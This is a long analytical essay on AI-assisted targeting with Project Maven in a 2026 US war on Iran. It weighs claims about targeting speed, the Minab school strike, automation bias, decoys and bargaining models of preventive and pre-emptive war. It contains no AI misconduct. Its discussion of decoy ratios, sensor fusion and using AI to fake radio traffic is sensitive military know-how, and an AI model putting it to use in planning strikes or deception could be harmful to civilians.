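The most quoted measurement comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise.

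A hundredth of the staff produced about the same output. This is a saving in labour, and it doesn't show that a full staff could produce a hundred times as much or that an army would win a war sooner. Probasco published no timings or error rates because the system was in operational use. Many of her interviewees had helped to build it, and the units in the exercises fired at practice targets.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but does not give the earlier figure. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a different comparison in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said 50 to 100 people spent six months planning US strikes on about a thousand targets in the 2003 war, while in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

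Sankar's company sells the system, and his numbers do not fit together well. By his figures, preparing a thousand targets took between 1,300 and 2,600 weeks of one person's work in 2003 and one week in 2026. That would be a gain of more than a thousandfold, yet he also spoke of making American troops 50 times more productive than the adversary. If his account of 2003 is right, the United States could already hit a thousand targets in a campaign then, and the main change since has been how much preparation it needs.

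The third figure, more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, comes from a White House accounting of 8 April. Central Command had counted 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the administration had counted 11,000 by the end of the month. After striking a thousand targets on the first day, US forces therefore struck roughly 450 a day until 11 March and about 280 a day after that.

Staffs were meanwhile using Maven far more. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use rose 89 per cent from one month to the next, and that peak daily use of language models, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), rose 4,425 per cent. If software had limited the campaign, strikes should have increased as its use did, but they fell. The fall could have other causes, such as a shortage of worthwhile targets, but it is a reason to doubt that the software's speed determined the pace of strikes.

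### How much of the tempo came from AI

The campaign's opening day depended heavily on work done in peacetime. According to former officers and people familiar with the campaign cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the United States had compiled a list of fixed targets over decades, and military lawyers checked it. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On this account, AI mainly helps with targets that move or that nobody has found yet.

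A later account gives the software a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September and based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. According to the investigation, the order for a large assault came in the last days of February, and staffs used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours.

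Both accounts can be true. Decades of intelligence supplied the candidate targets, and Maven helped staffs quickly turn them into an attack plan with aircraft and missiles assigned. Manson, who has reported on Maven for years, says the first day's thousand strikes were "not exclusively down to AI". Nobody can calculate AI's share from the public record, because no comparable campaign used the same aircraft, munitions and target lists without the software.

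Whether AI targeting opens a window of advantage depends partly on the target list and the aircraft. A state that buys good targeting software but has few bombers, few long-range missiles and outdated intelligence on its neighbour will not gain what the United States gained.

### What stays slow

Making one step of a process faster can save no more than the time that step took. American air staffs plan ordinary daily flights on a 72-hour timeline that is decades old. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco did her study, think AI offers a chance to revisit it. Suppose choosing targets takes 24 of the 72 hours and software makes this ten times faster. The cycle would still take about 50 hours. Urgent targets follow a quicker route, but they too must wait for an aircraft or a missile.

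Munitions run out sooner when targeting is faster. The war depleted the US Navy's stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the Navy asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in production, according to an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The article also says there is no evidence that targeting software caused the extra demand. Smaller arsenals would run out sooner. An army with 500 long-range missiles, firing one per target at the American first-day rate, would have none left after 12 hours. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was good at the tactical uses of data but not yet at linking its supply chains for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days.

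Good targets also run out. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that his list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Software can quickly refill a list, but the new targets may be less important or harder to verify.

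Legal review takes human attention, which does not speed up. The Army has said it hopes to make a thousand good decisions an hour with Maven, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Lawyers can review a fixed target in peacetime, months before an attack, but not a truck that appeared ten minutes ago. Under such time pressure, people tend to accept what a machine recommends, which researchers call automation bias.

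Damage assessment can be slower still. After a notable strike, American analysts normally carry out a third and final review that draws on all the available imagery and intelligence. By early July, nobody had ordered that review for the war's most notorious strike, according to a report carried by Egypt Independent. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. Without that check, an army cannot know what its strikes achieved.

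No software shortens the political decision to go to war, because a cabinet still has to weigh allies, retaliation and public opinion. Faster planning could even give the cabinet more time, because military staffs can start later and still be ready.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because it had once been part of the naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians had fenced it off, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds, according to the legal forum Just Security. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main database.

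In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI, and argued that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. Six months later, the Bloomberg investigation attributed it to outdated intelligence, staff cuts, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for that work reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, though it later added a function that checks for such inconsistencies.

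The two accounts differ more on blame than on events. People made the original error years earlier, and the rush of the first day left no chance to correct it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so Maven's exact role remains unsettled.

Faster targeting also turns more of the errors already in the data into strikes. If one entry in 200 on a target list is wrong, an army that strikes 1,000 targets hits about five wrong ones, and one that strikes 13,000 hits about 65. The actual error rate in Iran is not public.

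Advocates hoped that AI would reduce civilian harm, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Project Maven's early use did so. He describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home, a claim the US military rejected. Civilian deaths can rise for many reasons when a war intensifies, so the increase does not prove that the software caused it, but it does not support the promise of greater accuracy.

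### How large the lead is

Faster targeting helps little against a factory or an airbase, which even a slow staff can find and study months ahead. It should help more against targets that move, though the missile's flight time limits the gain. In the invented case, Belmark's launchers move every hour and Arland needs ten minutes to order a strike. If Arland's missile then flies for 30 minutes and cannot follow a launcher that drives away, Arland must sight the launcher in the first 20 minutes of its stay, so about one attempt in three succeeds.

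Better software would help Arland only a little. If orders took one minute, about 48 per cent of attempts would succeed, and even instant orders could not raise the share above half. Drones already circling over the area would help more, because they shorten the flight. Belmark can remove Arland's advantage without any software if it moves its launchers every 40 minutes.

### Whether a rival can see it

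The United States has advertised its lead. Officials published strike totals and praised Maven at conferences, and the Pentagon and Palantir released video demonstrations. But the totals also reflect bombers, missiles and decades of intelligence. A foreign general staff that reads "13,000 targets in 38 days" cannot tell how much of this it could copy by buying similar software, or how much harm a neighbour that bought it could do.

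The software is hard to inspect. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that companies keep their models and training data private, and that even the engineers often cannot trace how a model reached its answer. Governments also have reasons for secrecy, and a state with a real advantage would struggle to demonstrate it without helping its rival defeat it. The software can also change quickly. The 18th Airborne Corps developed and tested in 90-day cycles, so a rival's estimate could be several versions out of date.

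When so little is visible, leaders can easily believe in a temporary lead that does not exist. A government can overestimate a rival's software after seeing a series of strike figures, or its own after a successful exercise.

### How fast it spreads

RUSI lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose armed forces use AI in targeting. NATO bought Maven in March 2025, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). Lonergan stresses that private companies, which sell to both civilians and armies, produce most of the advances. Probasco counted at least 21 companies that had contributed software or AI to Maven, and interviewees put the number as high as 70.

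Language models may be the easiest component to replace. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by then. If the largest user can change models in well under a year, a rival with access to a comparable model can probably catch up on this component about as quickly.

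An army that depends on a foreign company for AI risks being refused a sale by the company or its government. Open-weight models reduce that risk because their developers publish the trained parameters. An army can copy such a model onto its own closed network and keep running it whatever the developer later decides.

Other parts of the system spread more slowly. The CSET researchers studied ammunition supply and air planning and found that the main obstacle to using AI was access to data, much of it in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep. An army also needs satellites and drones to supply the images, secure computers to process them, and staff who have practised together. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called secure computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, since the department cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres.

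The United States took nine years to go from founding Project Maven to using it in a large air campaign. A follower can copy a working design and buy better models than existed in 2017, so it should need less time, perhaps a few years if it already has the sensors. A lead of a few years is long enough to plan a war around, but it has no clear end date, because the rival improves by stages and its first system may work badly for a year or more.

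An ally can greatly shorten the lag. Ukraine could strike a launcher that American analysts had found without first building its own version of Maven. A state that expects its lead to last several years may find that its rival's ally has been supplying the rival with targets since the first week of the war.

### Dispersal, decoys and deception

A lagging state can also make its rival's software less useful by spreading out its forces, moving them more often and hiding them under nets. These old methods still work. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the Russians camouflage them.

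Because the software makes errors, decoys can fill its target list with false entries. Suppose Belmark has 20 real launchers and sets out 180 dummies. Arland's software recognises 84 per cent of the real launchers and mistakes 16 per cent of the dummies for real ones. It will list about 17 launchers and 29 dummies, so only 37 per cent of the entries are real. If bad weather reduces its accuracy to 60 per cent for both launchers and dummies, the list grows to 12 launchers and 72 dummies. Six in seven missiles would then hit nothing of value, and a faster staff would only use up its missiles sooner.

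In Lonergan's summary, the analyst Edward Geist argues that AI may help deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine", which would leave attacks on nuclear forces unreliable and nuclear deterrence intact. A defender could use AI to invent plausible radio traffic, plan the movements of decoys or work out which patterns the attacker's software looks for.

The attacker can respond by combining sensors. A plywood launcher may look right in a photograph but give off no heat or radio signals, and a system that compares all three will reject it. Belmark can add a heater and a transmitter, which makes each dummy more expensive. Arland's developers can also retrain their models. When soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, they worked with its developers to improve it.

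The outcome depends partly on price, which often favors the defender because a dummy costs much less than the missile that destroys it. Belmark could put out its dummies within weeks, long before its own software arrives. But neither government can know before the fighting how many dummies Arland's software will mistake for launchers. Arland's trials use dummies its own engineers thought of, so the trials will tend to make its lead look larger than it is.

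## Belief in a quick victory and the 2026 Iran war

An overstated trial result may reach a cabinet as a forecast of a short war with little destruction. Such a forecast can change three quantities in Powell's bargaining model: the share of the stakes that ministers expect war to destroy, the power they expect to lose by waiting, and their present chance of winning.

Belief in a quick victory encourages preventive war most directly by lowering the damage a cabinet expects. If Arland's officers persuade the cabinet that fast strikes will cut the damage from a fifth of the stakes to a tenth, a coming 20-point drop in Arland's odds of winning becomes a reason to attack. Delay also looks worse to a cabinet that overrates its lead, because it thinks it has more to lose when the lead ends. If Arland's true chance of winning is 55 per cent now and 50 per cent later, a cabinet that believes it is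 70 per cent now expects a drop of 20 points instead of five.

A higher chance of winning does not by itself make war likely. If both governments agree that Arland has become stronger and will stay stronger, Belmark gives up more in negotiations and neither side has to fight. War becomes more likely if Belmark disputes either point.

### When both sides expect to do well

Suppose Arland thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, while Belmark puts Arland's chance at 50 per cent. War would destroy a tenth of the stakes. Arland will accept no less than 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the stakes, and Belmark no less than 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. These minimums add up to 1.08, which is more than the whole, so no settlement satisfies both.

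The condition for war has the same form as the one for a shift in power, but neither side's power has to be changing. If G is the gap between the two estimates, bargaining fails when G(1−d) is greater than d. The gap must exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the stakes, and 25 points if it destroys a fifth.

Scholars call this false optimism, since at least one of the two governments must be wrong about its chances. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Van Evera treats false optimism and windows as separate causes of war. Fearon was more doubtful, arguing that two rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from private information or a mistake.

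Targeting software makes both possible. Arland knows how well its system did in trials, and Belmark knows how many dummy launchers it has built. Each has a private reason to be hopeful that it cannot reveal without weakening its position. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger with far more capable AI, whose military value is so hard to measure that two states could go to war, each expecting to win.

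### Technology and the short war

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon warns that wars often begin when an aggressor believes it can win quickly and easily. This belief often rests on a new technology that the aggressor thinks it has mastered before its enemy. He expects AI to be especially likely to encourage this belief because it speeds up war, and he singles out the idea that AI might offer a quick way to kill or cut off an enemy's leaders.

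His examples run from 1914 to 2022. In 1914, German planners counted on their railways to help them defeat France in time to turn on Russia. Hitler sent troops into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats. In Vietnam the United States relied on helicopters and bombing, and in 2003 the Bush administration hoped that precision strikes would make the war in Iraq easy.

These cases show that the mistake recurs, but not how often it leads to war, because O'Hanlon chose wars that went badly and did not count the governments that had a promising new weapon and stayed at peace. He concedes that quick victories do happen, and Israel's in 1967 and the American-led coalition's in 1991 both owed a good deal to superior air power. Some of his examples have little to do with new technology. Leaders can also expect a quick victory because of a recent success. Hitler's confidence in 1941 came partly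 from beating France the year before, and Putin's in 2022 perhaps from the easy seizure of Crimea in 2014.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three periods to explain why beliefs about a technology so often differ from its performance. Early on, people expect more than the technology can deliver and stop checking its output. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. He illustrates the period of distrust with a survey in which American soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when their capabilities were identical.

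Overconfidence is the more dangerous error for a government deciding on war, and Horowitz cites research linking it to war and miscalculation. Distrust is also risky, because if Belmark underrates Arland's software, it may refuse concessions it would have made had it known how good the software was. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people who know a little about AI are more likely to overrate it than people who know more. This suggests that ministers, who mostly see Maven's results on a screen, are more likely to overrate it than the analysts who correct its labels every day and know its faults.

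### Attacking a rival's AI project

The wider debate about AI and preventive war concerns AI dominance, a much larger prize than faster targeting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for it. Their ladder of measures begins with espionage, moves on to covert cyberattacks on the computers training a new model, and could end with missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, because no state has much to gain from racing ahead if it knows its rivals could wreck its project.

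The scheme depends on rivals being able to see a project, reach it, and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. If they cannot agree, one government may attack a project that the other considers routine.

Burdette and Demelash are much less alarmed. They apply the variables that shape pressure for preventive war to artificial general intelligence in three scenarios and judge the risk to be low, without giving a numerical probability. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly it already holds, which fits Levy's observation about weaker states because the holder of a monopoly would be attacking from strength. Another version of the work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement about preventive military action, which can include limited strikes.

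In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on this risk and Burdette's work at the low end. They themselves assume that a perceived threat could be enough to raise the risk. A rival has most reason to attack if it believes that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Reassurance is easier if the rival doubts any of these.

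A state can reassure a rival by sending costly signals, such as public promises that would embarrass it if broken, or by taking steps that make abusing its power difficult or impossible. Promises may fail because the state gains so much power that embarrassment no longer matters to it, or because the people who made them change their minds or leave office.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AI offers as large a military advantage as this debate assumes. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because a competent enemy makes itself unpredictable. If Belmark hides its launchers at random in one of four valleys, and Arland can search only one before they move, Arland finds them a quarter of the time however good its software is. Even the most admired surprise attacks were gambles. Germany's advance through the Ardennes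 in 1940 could have ended in encirclement if French and British generals had understood it sooner.

Weisiger finds similar limits on speed. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Heavy firepower destroys any system that gives one side an advantage, so an army can use its best equipment only as fast as it can replace it. He adds that military victory may not bring the desired political result, and that lack of force was not why the United States failed in Afghanistan and Iraq. He concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

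### What carries over to targeting

Weisiger's argument applies almost entirely to targeting, since he thinks armies can get many of the benefits of speed well before artificial general intelligence. He makes an exception that matters for Iran, which is that he expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies that are unprepared for modern battle. Fast targeting could therefore give a large military advantage over a weaker, non-nuclear state while changing little between two well-prepared states.

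The fear for national survival does not transfer, except perhaps to software that can find nuclear launchers.

Sabotage would also be less effective against targeting software than against the training of a new model. Destroying a data centre would delay training, but targeting software runs on many machines, and an army can reload it from a copy. To remove Belmark's future capability, Arland would have to destroy the drones, radars, launchers and trained staff that make the software useful, which would mean a full war. It could corrupt Belmark's data through a cyberattack, but Belmark could repair the damage. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe are therefore of little use against targeting, though states also have less reason to escalate because less is at stake.

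No state has the monopoly that most worries Burdette and Demelash, since several armed forces already use AI in targeting. A state can still lead a particular neighbour, as Arland leads Belmark, but it could not expect a preventive war to keep the technology from a rival for good, because the rival could buy it from someone else.

The problem of reassurance carries over in a milder form. Because Arland's lead will last only 18 months, Belmark needs to believe in Arland's restraint only for that long. Patell and Guest make the same point about advantages that a rival expects to be temporary. Arland would also gain less from breaking a promise, so embarrassment is more likely to outweigh the gains. But Arland's government could still lose office in month ten, and its successor might not keep the promise.

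States may also misjudge who owns the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. A rival that sees commercial models improve may similarly assume that targeting has improved as fast.

### The decision to attack Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Israel and Iran had fought a 12-day war in June 2025, during which American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The fullest account of the decision to attack in 2026 is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times reconstruction that relies on anonymous interviews.

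On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, argued to President Trump in the White House that waiting was riskier than acting, because Iran would speed up its missile production and make its nuclear programme immune to attack. Those present accepted part of this reasoning. They knew that Iran could add missiles and drones more quickly and cheaply than the United States could build interceptors to stop them.

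American officials repeated this preventive argument in public. All Israel News' *Secretary Rubio* reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said on 2 March that Iran would soon cross a "line of immunity". He later told the Senate that Iran had been on its way to doubling its arsenal, after which it could have overwhelmed any defence and done as it liked with its nuclear programme. In testimony quoted by The Cipher Brief, he called this a risk that "we were running out of time to address".

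The case for a nuclear deadline was weaker. Trump suggested that Iran had tried to rebuild its programme, but Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that he offered no evidence of a weapons effort. Satellite images showed some cleanup at the sites bombed in June but no sign that Iran had restarted the most sensitive work. At the final meeting, Trump's communications director, Steven Cheung, raised the problem that the administration had spent eight months insisting the June strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities.

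Officials also claimed pre-emption. In his address on 28 February, which CTV News printed in full, Trump spoke of "imminent threats". Rubio said the United States knew that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would respond by hitting American forces. An attack on those grounds would pre-empt retaliation for an ally's attack, not an Iranian first strike. The next day, Trump instead said he had believed Iran would attack first and that he might have forced Israel's hand. An earlier New York Times reconstruction, which The Nightly carried as *All the President's men* (2026), describes some of the administration's claims about imminence as false.

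Opportunity was also part of the case for war. According to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Netanyahu and senior aides told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades and saw a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme. Trump also wanted to become the president who ended clerical rule in Iran. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that the United States would have to deal with the Iranians eventually and might as well do it now. This is Levy's "better now than later" reasoning, and it assumes that a later war was coming anyway.

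These motives explain why Trump favoured war in 2026 better than they explain when he began it. Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) reports that the strike was originally planned for late March or early April. On 23 February, Netanyahu told Trump that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his top advisers would meet in one place in Tehran that Saturday. The CIA had fully confirmed the information by Thursday, and Trump gave the order on Friday afternoon.

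Khamenei's meeting can explain why the war began four or five weeks ahead of plan, but Iran's missile build-up cannot, because it would have mattered over many months. Waiting could even help in the short run. Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran* reports that on 14 January Netanyahu asked Trump to hold off until Israel had strengthened its missile defences and interceptor supplies. The Pentagon was not yet in position for a long campaign either.

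Published accounts differ over who pushed hardest for the war. Israelinfo's *«Сливы» о войне*, a Russian-language review of the leaks, contrasts January reports that Israel was urging delay with a Washington Post account, published on the first day of the war, that Netanyahu and the Saudi crown prince had pressed Trump to attack. It suggests that the anonymous sources may have been trying to shift responsibility. If Israel changed its advice between January and February, that would explain much of the contradiction, but everyone quoted after the war went badly had a reason to say they had been cautious.

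### What leaders expected and what followed

American intelligence officers spent the night of 11 February checking Netanyahu's presentation. They judged that the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. They thought the promised uprising and regime change were detached from reality, and the CIA director called both "farcical". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the first two aims.

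Trump expected a quick war and assumed that Iran would capitulate before it could block the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas leaves. His advisers could name two reasons for his confidence: Iran had responded weakly to the June bombing, and on 3 January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone.

Trump heard many warnings. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told him that killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government to power and that Iran would probably move to close the Strait of Hormuz. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that a long campaign would drain American weapons stocks, with no clear way to refill them quickly. But Caine also said the United States had a practically unlimited supply of cheap precision-guided bombs and could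 strike for weeks once it controlled the air. Trump seemed to think this cancelled out the warning.

| Expectation before the war | What had happened by later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A strike could kill the supreme leader | It killed him on the first day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him |
| Israel: a few weeks would be enough to destroy Iran's missile programme | Rubio claimed large cuts in launchers and drones, but Iran kept attacking ships |
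| Israel: Iran would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz | Commercial traffic was about 65 per cent below its pre-war level in early November |
| Israel: little danger to American interests in neighbouring countries | By late August, 18 American service members had died and 756 had suffered wounds |
| Israel: bombing and protests could help Iranians overthrow the regime | In August the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, still controlled the country |
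| Trump: the war would last four to six weeks | In mid-November it was in its ninth month |

The last row gives a range because *Six consequences after six months of war in Iran* (Lewis, Hunnicutt and colleagues, 2026) reports Trump's prediction as four weeks, while Ynet reports it as six. The shipping figure comes from Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026).

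The military results were substantial. Rubio defined victory as the destruction of Iran's defence industry and a large reduction in its launchers and drones, and SBS reported him saying the United States had achieved it. Democrats replied that Iran was still fighting. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reports that two rounds of diplomacy had produced pauses but no lasting agreement by August. That month Rubio told his foreign counterparts that the United States would avoid new strikes for now and rely on sanctions and a naval blockade, according to Axios' *Rubio tells allies U.S. shifting from strikes to sanctions on Iran* (2026). On 9 November Trump declared the war "militarily, effectively over". Nine days later Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described the talks as frozen.

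Fast targeting could help with the aims that the United States largely achieved, such as killing commanders and destroying launchers. It could do little about a hostile successor government or shipowners' fear of mines. This fits Weisiger's distinction between winning battles and getting the desired political result.

Evidence from before the war is a better guide to whether leaders were overoptimistic than the bad outcome, since a sensible gamble can also fail. Trump's own intelligence and military advisers told him that the strait was a serious danger and that an uprising was unlikely, and he dismissed the warning about the strait. Israel's forecasts were more optimistic than the CIA's, and Caine told Trump that the Israelis habitually oversold their plans.

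### Cause or instrument

Fast AI targeting may have helped to cause this war by making leaders more willing to attack, or it may only have served a war they had chosen for other reasons. Maven's part in the strikes on thousands of targets does not favor either explanation, because the armed forces would have been equally likely to use it in both cases.

Neither the New York Times reconstruction nor Axios's account of the final week mentions AI or targeting speed among the reasons for war. American officers did praise the software. Klare records that Admiral Cooper spoke of decisions "faster than the enemy can react", but that was on 11 March, after the war had begun.

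Silence is weak evidence that speed did not influence the decision, because reporters may not have asked about it and presidents seldom discuss software. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that speed influenced the decision, and that accounts this detailed would mention it 40 per cent of the time if it had and 5 per cent of the time if it had not. Finding no mention should reduce the suspicion only to about 14 per cent. Silence would settle the matter only if such accounts were much more likely to mention speed when it had influenced the decision.

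The deadline leaders described concerned Iranian missiles outnumbering American and Israeli interceptors. Nobody is on record as arguing that the United States had to fight before Iran acquired fast targeting of its own, or before the American lead in software ran out. The Iran war therefore gives little support to the strict claim about preventive war, that a fading lead in targeting is the reason to fight now. It could still support a looser version, in which fast targeting made leaders expect an easy war and so more willing to act on some other deadline.

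That looser version could plausibly be true. The Irish Times reported that at the final meeting on 26 February, Hegseth gave Trump estimates of how long the campaign would last and what forces it would need. If planners had counted on Maven to keep finding new targets, the software would have shaped those estimates even if nobody mentioned it. But Trump's known reasons for confidence were two recent successes, Venezuela and the June bombing, much as Hitler drew confidence from his victory over France.

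The quick work on target lists that the Bloomberg investigation described might also have made it easier to bring the attack forward by a month. But aircraft carriers and bombers had been moving into the region since late January, and the two governments had considered striking a week before they did, so much of the planning must already have been complete. The strike on Khamenei needed little mass targeting, because Israeli intelligence had supplied the time and place five days earlier.

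A similar tip brought forward the start of the Iraq war without any such software. On 19 March 2003 the CIA reported that Saddam Hussein was at a farm near Baghdad. President Bush approved a strike within hours, but Saddam was not there. Leaders have long found it hard to pass up a chance to kill an enemy ruler, and Trump's decision would fit that pattern even if AI had played no part.

Records from before 28 February could show which of the two claims is right. Military planners will have estimated how long the campaign would take, how many targets it would need and what it would cost. If the estimates became much more favourable once planners included Maven, and Trump or Hegseth relied on them, fast targeting helped to cause the war. If the estimates were much the same assuming slower staff work and more people, or if they reached Trump after he had made up his mind, fast targeting was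 only a means of fighting it. Several of his advisers said he had effectively decided weeks before the last meeting, so the estimates from January and early February matter more than the briefing of 26 February.

Maven was already in wide use in June 2025, when Trump chose a limited attack on Iran's nuclear sites, and in January 2026, when he agreed to wait. Between June and February, mass protests shook Iran's government and Trump saw the raid on Venezuela succeed. After the January decision, American forces assembled in the region. To argue that software led Trump to choose war in February, one would need to show that it also improved in those months and that his advisers knew it had.

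## First-strike advantage and shorter decision time

The United States chose when to attack Iran and spent about a month moving its forces into place. Two rivals in a crisis may have only hours, because each suspects that the other is about to attack. The motive is then pre-emption, and a state's decision depends on how much it would gain by firing first, regardless of how it expects its power to change over the next two years.

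### When no settlement is safe

In Powell's notation, a state's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its rival does. The first-strike advantage is the difference, 2f. Arland would win 70 per cent of the time if it struck first and 50 per cent if Belmark did, so p is 0.6 and f is 0.1.

If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, Arland can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of them from attacking first. Belmark would win half of the wars it started, so it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. These add up to 1.08, so no division of the stakes can give both states that much. If war destroys a fifth, the figures fall to 0.56 and 0.40, and any settlement that leaves Arland with between 0.56 and 0.60 gives neither state a reason to attack.

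In general, no settlement satisfies both sides when 2f(1−d) is greater than d, a condition that Powell credits to Fearon. The condition holds when 2f exceeds about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the stakes, or 25 if it destroys a fifth. These thresholds are the same as for a shift in power between two periods.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage causes a shift in power, as in the preventive case. If Arland negotiates tonight instead of attacking, Belmark can attack first tomorrow. Waiting therefore raises Belmark's chance of winning a war by 20 points, from 30 per cent if Arland strikes tonight to 50 per cent. Belmark gains the same 20 points in the preventive case when its new software arrives. In both cases, bargaining fails if the shift is larger than what the states would save by avoiding war and they are patient enough.

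Powell adds that there is still a settlement both sides would prefer to war. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, a 60–40 split leaves Arland and Belmark better off than a war that neither started by surprise. But Arland could get 0.63 of the stakes by breaking the agreement with a surprise attack, and Belmark could get 0.45, so neither can trust the other to keep it. A government that wants peace should therefore try to make surprise less rewarding, for example by moving its launchers out of easy reach.

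A first-strike advantage too small to cause a war by itself can still make one more likely. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a set of teaching notes, explains that it narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. When war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the range is 20 points wide if neither side gains from surprise, and four points wide in Arland's case. An offer five points from the middle of the range is acceptable to both sides in the first case but can lead to war in the second.

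Faster targeting can raise or lower the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side keeps 20 launchers in known garrisons. An attacker with a slow targeting staff might destroy three before the rest drove away, while one with a fast staff might destroy 12, so speed makes surprise much more valuable. If the launchers are already hidden in forests, however, firing reveals their positions. A defender with fast software could then destroy each launcher minutes after its first shot, and the state that fired first would lose more launchers. Hiding launchers early in a crisis removes much of the temptation to strike first, but the rival may see crews leaving their garrisons and conclude that an attack is coming.

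### Fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in what he believes is self-defence.

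Suppose, in the bargaining model, that two equally strong states have split the stakes evenly. Each can strike now or wait, and waiting carries some chance that the other strikes first. The table shows how likely a state must think an imminent attack is before striking first looks better.

| First-strike advantage | War destroys 0.1 of the stakes | War destroys 0.2 | War destroys 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
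| 5 points | 38% | 67% | 79% |
| 10 points | 5% | 43% | 62% |
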